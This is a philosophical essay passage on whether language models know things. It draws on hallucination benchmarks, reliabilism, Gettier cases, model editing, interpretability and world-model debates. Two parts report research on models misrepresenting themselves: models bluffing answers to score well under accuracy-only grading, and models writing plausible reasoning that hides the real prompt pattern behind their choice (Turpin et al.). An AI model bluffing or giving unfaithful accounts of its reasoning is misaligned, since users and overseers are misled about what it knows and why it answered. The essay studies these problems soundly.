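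They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. To elicit answers only from a model that is more than *t* confident, the test should deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to decline and score 0. Under this rule, the invented model scores 942 − 174 = 768 if it answers everything and 882 − 54 = 828 if it declines the obscure questions.

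Two real models show the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. By the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly, the older model did slightly better. But when the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. Neither would satisfy Thagard, although SimpleQA contains many questions that few people could answer.

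A student who bluffs on some questions in a zoology exam to please the examiner may still know the other answers. The same may be true of a language model, but anyone who defends it this way has to show that something in the model distinguishes its guesses from its other answers.

### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%. A forecaster who is always 50% sure and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but unreliable. Calibration is still useful, because a calibrated model could distinguish the obscure questions from the textbook ones and decline to answer the hundred obscure ones.

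In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the part of posttraining that rewards preferred answers. So pretraining had produced a fairly accurate signal of what the model was likely to get right, and later training had distorted it. OpenAI measured confidence using the probabilities of the letters A to D, and it is less clear what a model's confidence is when it writes freely.

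A well-calibrated model may also fail to convey its uncertainty to the user. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right, but begins every reply with "The answer is". Its confidence is accurate, but users couldn't tell from the wording that 15 of the answers are wrong.

More recent tests measure what models do when they are unsure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and science. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often it is wrong overall. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed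 by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November 2025, the best model in the original version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had a rate of 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The questions have changed, so the comparison is only rough.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. But its net score, which rewards right answers and subtracts for wrong ones, was 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly a quarter of those it answered. By the same arithmetic, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so about 7% of its answers were wrong. Fable's answers were therefore less trustworthy than Carbon's, even though it got more questions right. No OpenAI model was in the top three on any of these measures, though GPT-6 Astra had led the previous version with a net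 score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis. The questions cover far more than biology, and they are much harder than the one about platypus eggs.

These results matter for a condition Goldman added in 1979. A belief from a reliable process is still unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. A plausible example is a birdwatcher who glimpses a rare duck and doesn't raise the binoculars round her neck. Language models can run a simple check by answering twice and comparing the answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They later had four leading models, including GPT-5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the answers differed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced the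 number of correct answers. On Goldman's condition, an answer that would have failed this check is unjustified, but the answer about platypus eggs would almost certainly pass.

### Reliable without knowing why

Two imaginary cases persuaded many philosophers that reliability is not enough. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought it was irrational of Norman to accept this, since from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. In Keith Lehrer's 1990 case, a surgeon has secretly put a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Mr Truetemp thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks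 so. Lehrer concluded that Mr Truetemp has correct information without knowledge.

ChatGPT looks rather like Truetemp. Its developers built a mechanism into it that produces true sentences about platypuses, and it never looked at a platypus or weighed one report against another. Unlike Truetemp, it can explain where its answers come from, because its training texts include descriptions of language models and of the tests they have taken. Grok 3, a model from xAI, gave Thagard error rates for itself of near zero on simple factual questions and 20–30% on harder ones. Thagard was impressed and wished people were as aware of their limits. But Grok's figures came from the same source as its other answers, and unless they matched a measurement, they might have been guesses too. If Truetemp read the surgeon's notes, he would have a reason to trust his thoughts about temperature, and he would start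 to doubt them if he read there that the device fails in the cold. A chatbot that can list its weaknesses but still guesses at a birthday is not yet using what it has read to decide when to doubt its answers.

People often know things without knowing why they believe them. Most adults who know that platypuses lay eggs have forgotten where they learned it, though they have a general idea that their memory is good, which Truetemp lacks for his device. Cappelen and Dever point out that knowledge need not be sophisticated, since a dog knows where its food bowl is, though it has presumably never considered whether its eyesight is reliable. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which requires only a reliable ability, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires some view of how reliable that ability is. On this account, ChatGPT could have animal knowledge about platypuses,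 but it would need to recognise its own limits better before it had much reflective knowledge.

People's judgments about these cases are also not very firm. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature right after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing right after reading about someone who clearly had it. So Truetemp is weak evidence against reliabilism, and even weaker evidence against a claim about machines.

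### Does ChatGPT have evidence?

Internalists require more than a good track record, and Cappelen and Dever think ChatGPT can meet that requirement too. They consider the objection that a language model has no senses, so it has no evidence, and therefore no justification or knowledge. They reply that it can usually give good reasons for its answers. When they asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, ChatGPT described the band's sound and lyrics and named groups that followed them. The simplest case is when you tell ChatGPT what colour your car is and ask it a minute later. Its evidence is then what you told it.

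The model's evidence is harder to identify for something it learned in training, such as that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Cappelen and Dever deny that the training texts told it so, because the network understood no English when training began and so couldn't be told anything in English. The finished model also says many things that were in none of the texts and rejects many that were.

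Cappelen and Dever suggest instead that the model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence the model possesses. English speakers feel that "Platypuses eggs lay the" is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule. This feeling is evidence about grammar because it comes from long exposure to the language. Training has given the model a comparable feeling for what comes next. They even compare this to a sense that humans lack, which the model uses to see what the capital of Mongolia is. They allow that this may be evidence, and justification, only in an extended sense of those words.

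The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks. What speakers say largely determines what is grammatical in their language, so a feeling trained on their usage is a good guide to grammar. But what people say about platypuses doesn't determine whether they lay eggs, and the tongue map felt right to a generation of students even though it is wrong. The argument also counts the same disposition twice. In Cappelen and Dever's simple model of belief, ChatGPT believes something because it is disposed to say it. If that disposition is also its evidence, then it has evidence for everything it believes, including hallucinated birthdays. They could correctly reply that evidence sometimes misleads, as eyesight does, but then the disposition supports a belief only where it tends to be right, and the argument depends on reliability again.

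### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The Velvet Underground example also assumes that the reasons ChatGPT wrote down helped produce its answer. Later in the same chapter, Cappelen and Dever ask how many ways a four-person race can end if exactly two runners tie. Claude answers 36 and can explain that there are six ways to choose the tied pair and, for each pair, six ways to order it and the other two runners. Cappelen and Dever concede that this explanation might have played no part in producing the answer, but they count it as good evidence of reasoning.

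A written explanation can affect a model's answer only if it comes first, because the model produces text from left to right. Reasons that it writes after "36" can't have caused it to write "36". They might still describe what went on inside the network, but that would need separate evidence. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, went through the letters one at a time and correctly found one. Although these are different models, going through the letters very probably explains why R1 got the right answer.

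The steps a model writes before its answer can also hide the real basis for that answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on the next question and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Researchers can test whether a step matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes too. If a model reasons that platypuses produce milk and are therefore mammals, a researcher could replace the first step with "Platypuses produce no milk". If the model still concluded that they are mammals, it was probably not relying on the step about milk, and might simply have learned the conclusion, as most people have.

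Externalists can accept this because the belief could be justified by how it traces back to Caldwell, even if the written reasons contribute nothing. Internalists would require such a test for each answer before calling it justified, since they can't accept a justification that bypasses the written reasons.

### Right by accident

Some correct answers are lucky. If one of DeepSeek's three dates had been Kalai's real birthday, nobody would say that it knew the date. Sosa and the British philosopher Duncan Pritchard explain such judgments by requiring knowledge to be *safe*, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Asking a chatbot the same question in different words tests for something similar. It will say that platypuses lay eggs nearly every time, but the birthday it gives will often change. A model that had learned the tongue map would also repeat it every time, so the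 test detects guesses but not inherited mistakes.

Gettier's cases are harder because the believer has good grounds but is still right only by luck. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how many eggs Matilda, the zoo's platypus, has laid this year. ChatGPT has access to a "zoo records" tool that has always been accurate. Today the database is down, and the tool passes the question to a second language model, which guesses "two" because that is a common number for platypuses. Matilda has indeed laid two eggs. ChatGPT replies that, according to the zoo's records, she has laid two. Its answer is true and rests on a source it had good reason to trust, but it would have given the same answer if she had laid one.

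Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that many programs that let a language model use tools produce Gettier cases by design, because they treat whatever a tool returns as an observation. If the tool is itself a language model, the program gives its guess the same standing as a database entry, although nobody has observed anything. They say a better second model wouldn't help, because it would still be generating statements instead of observing. They recommend that developers label each tool as an observer (such as a sensor or a database), a computation on observations, or a generator, and never accept a generator's output as an observation.

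They support this with definitions, a short proof and sample code, but no measurements, so we don't know how often real systems make this error. Their rule also treats everything a language model generates as weakly supported, however accurate the model is. A reliabilist would object that a model that answers 98% of textbook questions correctly can be a better source than a neglected database. The labels would still help in Matilda's case, because ChatGPT could then output that platypuses often lay two eggs and that it has no record of hers.

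## Is there anything inside the model that amounts to tacit knowledge?

When ChatGPT answers correctly without tools, whatever produces the answer must be in its network. But two networks could give the same answers to every question about platypuses and still work differently. In one, a single internal state for "platypuses are mammals" might produce the answers about fur, milk and warm blood. In the other, each answer might rest on its own stored association, as if a student had one flash card for fur and another for milk.

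Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a network of the first kind has tacit knowledge, and that early evidence suggests some language models are of this kind. She takes her definition from a 1990 paper by the philosopher Martin Davies on connectionist networks (an older term for neural networks).

### What Davies requires

Davies uses "tacit" to describe how a system contains a rule or a fact. People often use the word for knowledge that its owner can't put into words, but that sense isn't relevant here because ChatGPT can easily say "Platypuses are mammals." Davies places tacit knowledge between two other cases.

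Tacit knowledge is stronger than conformity and weaker than explicit knowledge. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour merely fits the rule. A network that correctly sorts pictures into cats and dogs conforms to the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats, and also to the rule that animals with slit pupils are cats, but we can't tell from its answers which rule it uses, if either. A program has explicit knowledge when, for example, it looks up the sentence "Platypuses are mammals" in a database. A system with tacit knowledge contains no such sentence, but some structure inside it has the same effect on its answers.

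The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could tell which of several unstated rules guides a speaker when all of them fit what she says. Gareth Evans showed how one might, using an imagined language whose ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words. Both understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker forgets a name, she loses all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first could lose any one of them alone.

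Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one component of the system is a common cause of them all.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that share a meaning also share a physical property, which brings that component into play. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

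Budding thinks language models easily meet the first condition, since the words in a question and its answer conventionally refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would dispute this for the words in the answer. The second condition is the most important, and testing it requires an experiment on the network.

### A test for the platypus

A researcher could find the activity that represents platypuses as mammals and replace it with the corresponding activity for reptiles. If a single state produces all the model's answers about platypuses as mammals, its answers should now be that platypuses have scales, produce no milk and are cold-blooded. Its answers about kangaroos and about where platypuses live should stay the same. If each answer depends on its own association, changing one will leave the others unchanged. Replacing "mammal" with "bird" would be a poorer test, because birds are also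 warm-blooded.

The result would probably be mixed. Many texts mention the platypus's fur, so a network could learn about the fur directly as well as through "mammal". A biologist who came to believe that platypuses were reptiles would still remember that they have fur. A better question is whether platypuses' mature red blood cells have nuclei. These cells have nuclei in reptiles but not in mammals, and few texts discuss them in platypuses. A model that answers "No" is probably relying on the fact that platypuses are mammals, so after the change it should answer "Yes".

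### Can a neural network have a common cause?

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. A conventional program uses the same symbol for "coffee" wherever it occurs. A neural network represents the word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for "a cup of coffee". If inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they all engage the same component.

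Budding replies that this condition is stricter than necessary. In a language model, words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She argues that this similarity is enough, because it lets the network recognise related inputs and process them in the same way. She admits that it is hard to confirm that the processing is the same.

She may be conceding too much about inputs that contain the same word. The token "coffee" starts with the same vector in every sentence, so these inputs do share an exact property. Similarity matters more when two inputs share a meaning but no words, as with "platypus" and "Ornithorhynchus". But similarity can't be sufficient, because "platypus" and "echidna" presumably have similar vectors too, and a model still has to give different answers about what the two animals eat.

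### Editing a stored fact

Budding's main example is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for where early language models such as GPT-J store facts. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a model continues with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the network's activity until it stopped producing "Paris", then restored the original values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some of the most important values were in the middle layers, in components called multilayer perceptrons. These process each token's vector separately, after attention has brought in information from other tokens.

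Meng and colleagues suggested that such a component works like a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the vector that the network has built up for "Eiffel Tower", and the value *v* carries what it has learned about the tower, including the city. A matrix *W*, made up of parameters, turns one into the other:

v = Wk.

The researchers calculated a new value *v\** that would make the model output "Rome" as the tower's location. They then replaced *W* with a matrix *W′* such that W′k = v\* and other keys kept nearly the same values.

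The edited models also gave the new location when the researchers reworded the question, and their answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. In one example, after an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model's output placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. Budding points out that we should expect this if one component is the common cause of the answers. She calls the evidence preliminary, because some edits did not change the answers to reworded questions and some affected unrelated answers.

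In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layer that the first experiment picked out. Perhaps the network stores the fact in several places, or perhaps a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. An edit might even create a common cause that wasn't there before, because a strong enough signal for "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up could override a dozen separate associations with Paris. The restoration experiment is better evidence on this point because it doesn't change the parameters.

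Rewording a question is also too weak a test for the platypus example. It could show that one state lies behind "Platypuses are mammals" and "The platypus belongs to the mammals", but not that the same state lies behind the answers about milk and blood. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a model also changed its answers about related facts, such as Messi's league after an edit to his team. The editing methods often failed to change the related answers. Models did better when the researchers left the parameters alone and stated the new fact in the prompt, so the models could draw many of the consequences of a fact they were given. A model whose parameters had been edited might call platypuses reptiles and still say that they produce milk. That could mean that the answer about milk has its own association, or that the edit missed part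 of the common state.

### Tracing an answer through the network

Other researchers have followed an answer through a network without editing its parameters. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", a study of the internal workings of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activity down into "features", patterns that are mostly active for one recognisable thing, and worked out which features influenced which others. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

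So the model used an intermediate step that it never wrote down. Going from "platypus" to "mammal" to "no nuclei" would have the same structure. But the tracing also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", as well as the one through Texas. A shared state and a separate association can therefore contribute to the same answer, and asking which of the two a model has may be too simple.

The same study found features that affect whether the model answers. Features for declining to answer are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan's activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers that he plays basketball. When given an invented name, Michael Batkin, the model declined to name his sport. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it answered that Batkin played chess.

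This is one way a network might separate its guesses from its other answers, though recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. The researchers trace influences through a simplified copy of the network, a method they said gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The result about Texas is more secure because they also swapped the features in the real model.

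### Answers that a model has but never gives

A network may also contain an answer that it doesn't produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such "hidden knowledge" in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as whom somebody married or which company makes a product. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from each model and added the right one if it hadn't come up.

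They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. Some used the probability that the model would produce each answer. Another asked the model whether the answer was true and measured the probability of the reply "True". The last was a probe that they had trained on the network's internal activity. For each method they calculated

K = (number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

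One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The example lists two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When answers were scored by the model's probability of producing them, the right answer scored higher in three pairs, which gives K = 0.375, and "BMW" came first by a wide margin. When the probe scored them, the right answer scored higher in all eight. Yet the model had not produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

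On average, the probe's K was about 40% higher than that of the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the right answer.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in that state usually recognise the word when they hear it, and the models showed something similar. Asking the models whether an answer was true distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of producing them did. But the probe, which is not part of the model, did better still. Where only the probe can pick out the right answer, Davies would have little reason to speak of tacit knowledge, because he introduced the notion to explain what a system does, and here the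 information doesn't lead the model to give the right answer.

Newer models seem to have a similar problem with retrieval. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By their definition, a model *encodes* a fact if, given the article up to the missing item, it can usually supply that item, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question about it. It *knows* the fact only if it can usually answer four questions without the article, two in each direction. "Usually" means in more than half of the answers that a grader could mark right or wrong.

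An article might say that William Caldwell obtained an egg-laying platypus in 1884. A model encodes the date if it can fill in "1884" after reading the preceding text. It knows the fact only if it can answer both when Caldwell obtained the animal and which zoologist obtained one in 1884, with each question asked in two different wordings.

By these standards GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The leading models were only slightly less likely to encode obscure facts than popular ones, but were much worse at recalling them. A wrong answer from models like these is therefore often poor evidence that they lack the information.

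However, "encoding" in this sense may be a weak standard. A model that has memorised a Wikipedia article word for word would meet it, just as a student can complete a sentence memorised from a flash card. Calderon and colleagues also infer what a model has stored from its answers alone, so their results can't show whether a single internal state causes several answers.

### When a fact works in only one direction

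The demand for answers in both directions comes from 2023 work by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who showed that a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to give A when asked about B. They called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This looked like strong evidence that models store sequences of words and not facts, since anyone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can normally work out who her son is.

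The 2026 results weaken that conclusion. Calderon and colleagues found that models still did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from four options. Reasoning before answering helped most with reverse questions and obscure facts. They conclude that the fact is in the network but the model has trouble retrieving it when the question is reversed. Reasoning may help because the model can generate candidate answers and check each one in the direction it learned, though this is a guess.

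People also recall some things more easily in one direction than the other. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and a language learner may understand a foreign word when she reads it but fail to think of it when she needs it. This matters for Davies's test because a common cause may explain only part of the pattern one would expect. A single state might help cause the model's answers to every wording of the question about when Caldwell found his platypus, but contribute little to its answer when someone asks who found one in 1884.

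### Is it knowledge, or only stored information?

If researchers found one state behind a model's answers about platypus milk, body temperature and blood cells, the model might in that respect resemble a vet's computer program that stores the word "mammal" once, in its platypus entry, and uses it to print advice about coats, milk and body temperature. If someone changes the entry to "reptile", all the advice changes. Davies would count the entry as explicit rather than tacit, but it is still a common cause of the advice, and few people would say that the program knows that platypuses are mammals, except in the sense in which a phone knows where it is.

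Ordinary knowledge doesn't require a common cause either. A biologist may have learned about the fur from a museum specimen and about the milk from a lecture. She knows both facts even if no single state in her brain connects them. But a common cause would answer the worry that ChatGPT's biology is a huge pile of flash cards. The result about Texas is already some evidence against the flash card view, at least for questions of the same kind.

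A bigger difference from ordinary knowledge is that tacit knowledge in Davies's sense can be false, which makes it more like belief. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may have one state behind all its answers that put the tower there, and it then meets Davies's conditions as well as it did before the edit. But nobody can know that the tower is in Rome, because it isn't. To count as knowledge in the ordinary sense, the model's tacit knowledge would at least have to be true, and not just by luck. The American linguist Noam Chomsky, who had explained people's command of grammar as tacit knowledge, later offered the verb "cognize" to those who objected to "know".

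The comparison with belief can also be disputed. Budding mentions the objection that a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it, and that such tacit knowledge operates only in special circumstances, whereas a belief can be useful almost anywhere. Evans compared a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill with a man who believes the food is poisonous. Both can avoid the food, but the man can also warn his family about it or feed it to an enemy.

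On this point, the facts in a language model look more like beliefs than the rules of grammar do. Male platypuses have venomous spurs, and ChatGPT can use this fact in advice to a keeper, a crossword clue or the plot of a murder mystery. If one internal state contributes to all three, it has a much wider range of uses than a rule about plural verbs. Broersen would deny that a single state contributes to them all, and the edits that failed to change related facts give him some support.

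Millière and Buckner suggest using a model's mistakes to test whether such a state represents something or is merely a link in a causal chain. If a model generates the false claim that platypus red blood cells have nuclei, researchers could check whether its internal state had classified the platypus as a reptile, change the state to "mammal" and see whether the answer becomes correct. A correct answer would be some evidence that the model had misrepresented the animal. As with the frog and the bee, whether "reptile" is a mistake also depends on what the state has the function of representing.

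Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense, and values it mainly for explaining and changing what models do. On this view, "ChatGPT tacitly knows that platypuses are mammals" uses "knows" in an extended sense. The sentence could be literally true in that sense if the model has the right structure, but it would not follow that ChatGPT knows this as a biologist does.

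## Does knowing require a body and a conscious life in the world?

Even if researchers found a single state behind everything ChatGPT outputs about platypuses as mammals, a sceptic could still object that the network has never been near a river, has nothing to gain or lose there, and feels nothing. People learn about the world as living animals that move around, handle things and notice what happens. A short exchange in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* was about whether knowledge depends on that kind of life.

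### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) began the exchange by granting language models "instrumental knowledge". In their sense, a system has instrumental knowledge of a truth because of what it can do. It must be able to state the truth in reply to an ordinary question and also handle a wide range of other tasks. A phone that can report only its own position fails the second condition.

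They trace these abilities to the tasks implicit in ordinary text. "TL;DR" usually comes before a summary, and a French sentence beside an English one is often a translation. A network predicts the next word better if it first identifies which task the writer was doing. That takes more than grammar, but it may take very little information about the world. A program might turn "L'ornithorynque pond des œufs" into good English by matching patterns across the two languages, without any internal representation of an egg.

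People usually have what Yildirim and Paul call "worldly knowledge". It rests on a world model, a mental representation that captures how the parts of the real thing are related and what causes what. A keeper who knows that platypuses lay eggs can picture a small, soft-shelled egg that the mother warms against her belly, and work out what will happen if the mother stays away too long. By their definition, a person has worldly knowledge of a statement only if the statement is about things in the world and she uses her world model to grasp it.

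To show the difference, they asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The physics is the same, so GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for rarer phrases. One pair of questions put to a 2023 model is little evidence about the models of 2026, but they could be tested the same way, by keeping the situation the same and making the words less familiar.

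Yildirim and Paul think a network might get a world model from text alone, because its parameters are too few to store the training text word for word. It therefore has to compress the text, and one efficient way to compress many descriptions of falling objects is to represent how objects fall. But there are many other ways to compress text, and they admit that the idea involves "a leap of faith".

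Their best evidence comes from Othello, a game in which players capture discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in randomly generated games. It received only lists of moves, without a board or any rules. The researchers could still tell from its internal activity which squares were black, white or empty. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match. In a similar result from biology, researchers at Meta trained a model to fill gaps in the amino-acid sequences of proteins, and its activity carried information about which amino acids touch when the protein folds.

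These results show that predicting sequences can produce a representation of whatever generated them. It is less certain that predicting text about platypuses produces a representation of platypuses. The Othello network needed more than a million training examples, and every square had its own token, whereas text about rivers doesn't list the state of each stretch of water. Even for colours, a much simpler domain than animal behaviour, one study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how similar people perceive colours to be and how similar a language model's representations of them are.

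Yildirim and Paul expect most language models to have instrumental knowledge with only partial worldly knowledge. A detailed world model takes a lot of computation, and training favours only as much detail as common tasks need. A rough one is enough to say which way a liquid will flow, but not to trace its exact path. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT might represent enough about platypus eggs for a school exam and too little to predict whether two of them would roll apart on a sloping tray. (The eggs are sticky, so they would probably stay together.)

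### The reply that models know nothing

In the 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. A map can help someone get home, but it doesn't know the way, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. Goddu and colleagues think the same is true of a language model, because it is a tool too. Its answers are true and relevant only by our standards, and the tasks it performs are ours.

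Serving someone else's purposes doesn't rule out knowledge. Breeders and trainers shape a guide dog for its owner's purposes, and the dog still knows the way to the station. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting its dinner. So the important part of their claim is that a language model has no purposes of its own.

They also say that a model never becomes the thing it models. That is true of a weather model, which produces no rain. But a computer model of someone doing sums really does produce sums, and a program that imitates a chess player plays chess. The question is whether imitating a knower is more like imitating rain or imitating arithmetic, and calling a system a "model" doesn't settle it.

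Their argument about causes is stronger. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, over and over, could soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of this kind of prediction can give an understanding of what it is to *make* something happen. They add that Yildirim and Paul use "instrumental knowledge" in almost the opposite sense to psychologists, who already use it for what an animal learns from the effects of its own actions, as when a rat finds that pressing a lever brings food.

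The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom they cite, has a notation for the difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that we *observe* X, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability if we *bring about* X. A male platypus's venom glands swell in the breeding season, which is also when females lay eggs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the season lasts a quarter of the year, that the glands are swollen only then, and that new eggs appear in 40% of the weeks in the season and in none outside it. Then

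P(eggs | swollen glands) = 0.4,

but if a vet made the glands swell with an injection at a random time of year,

P(eggs | do(swollen glands)) = ¼ × 0.4 + ¾ × 0 = 0.1,

which is the same as the chance of new eggs in any random week. The injection makes no difference, because the season causes both the eggs and the swelling. If the swelling itself triggered egg-laying, the zoo's weekly records could look exactly the same, yet the injection would raise the chance to 0.4. Someone who had only the records could predict eggs well and still not know which story was true.

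But language models learn from more than records of this kind, because their training texts also describe experiments, including what people did, what they expected and what happened. When a network is trained on a report that a vet removed the glands and the females laid eggs as usual, it has information about an intervention, although somebody else carried it out. Students learn most of their causal biology this way. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks only to imitate an expert's recorded experiments. Once allowed to run their own experiments, the networks could find and use causal links absent from the training data. This counts against the claim that no amount of prediction is enough, though these were simple artificial systems.

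Goddu and colleagues can answer that a student understands reports of experiments because she has been pushing and dropping things since infancy. They cite evidence that children develop the concept of a cause from their own and other people's purposeful actions. But evidence about how children get a concept doesn't show that this is the only way to get it.

Yildirim and Paul responded in the same journal, in a letter whose title includes the phrase "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". Their original article bears on both. The Othello network is an example of how a system can acquire more than a list of what usually follows what by learning to predict, since changing its representation of the board changes its moves. The example doesn't show that the network understands why the rules are as they are. Yildirim and Paul characterise instrumental knowledge in terms of a system's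 abilities, without specifying whether the system is an agent. Goddu and colleagues would object that a thing that does nothing has no abilities. Yildirim and Paul also call the result "knowledge of true propositions" without explaining why abilities should amount to knowledge, so their definition can't persuade anyone who doubts that they do.

### Old sense, new sense or new subject?

In a lecture to neuroscientists, *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, Paul (2024) suggested that a language model has a certain type of mind and a corresponding type of knowledge. In a later taxonomy, she arranges kinds of knowledge from the roundworm *C. elegans* to language models, and she proposes designing a new concept for what the models have. She and Yildirim had already argued in an article that the arrival of these systems resembles a scientific revolution, in which old concepts stop fitting the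 cases people need to describe.

The worm shows why a single scale from less to more knowledge would not be enough. It is about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. It has a body, acts for itself and has a great deal at stake, but it knows next to nothing. A language model has a great deal of information, but it has no body, does not act for itself and has nothing at stake. Our ordinary concept of knowledge developed around people, who have the body, the stakes and the information together, so we never had to decide which of them mattered.

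Philosophers could design a new concept of knowledge to assess the claim that "ChatGPT knows biology". The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended replacing everyday concepts with better ones. In one of his examples, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that was more useful to them. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that doing this to a philosophical problem changes the subject. If a person asks whether ChatGPT knows biology and is told that it has instrumental knowledge of biology, she may fairly say that she was asking about something else.

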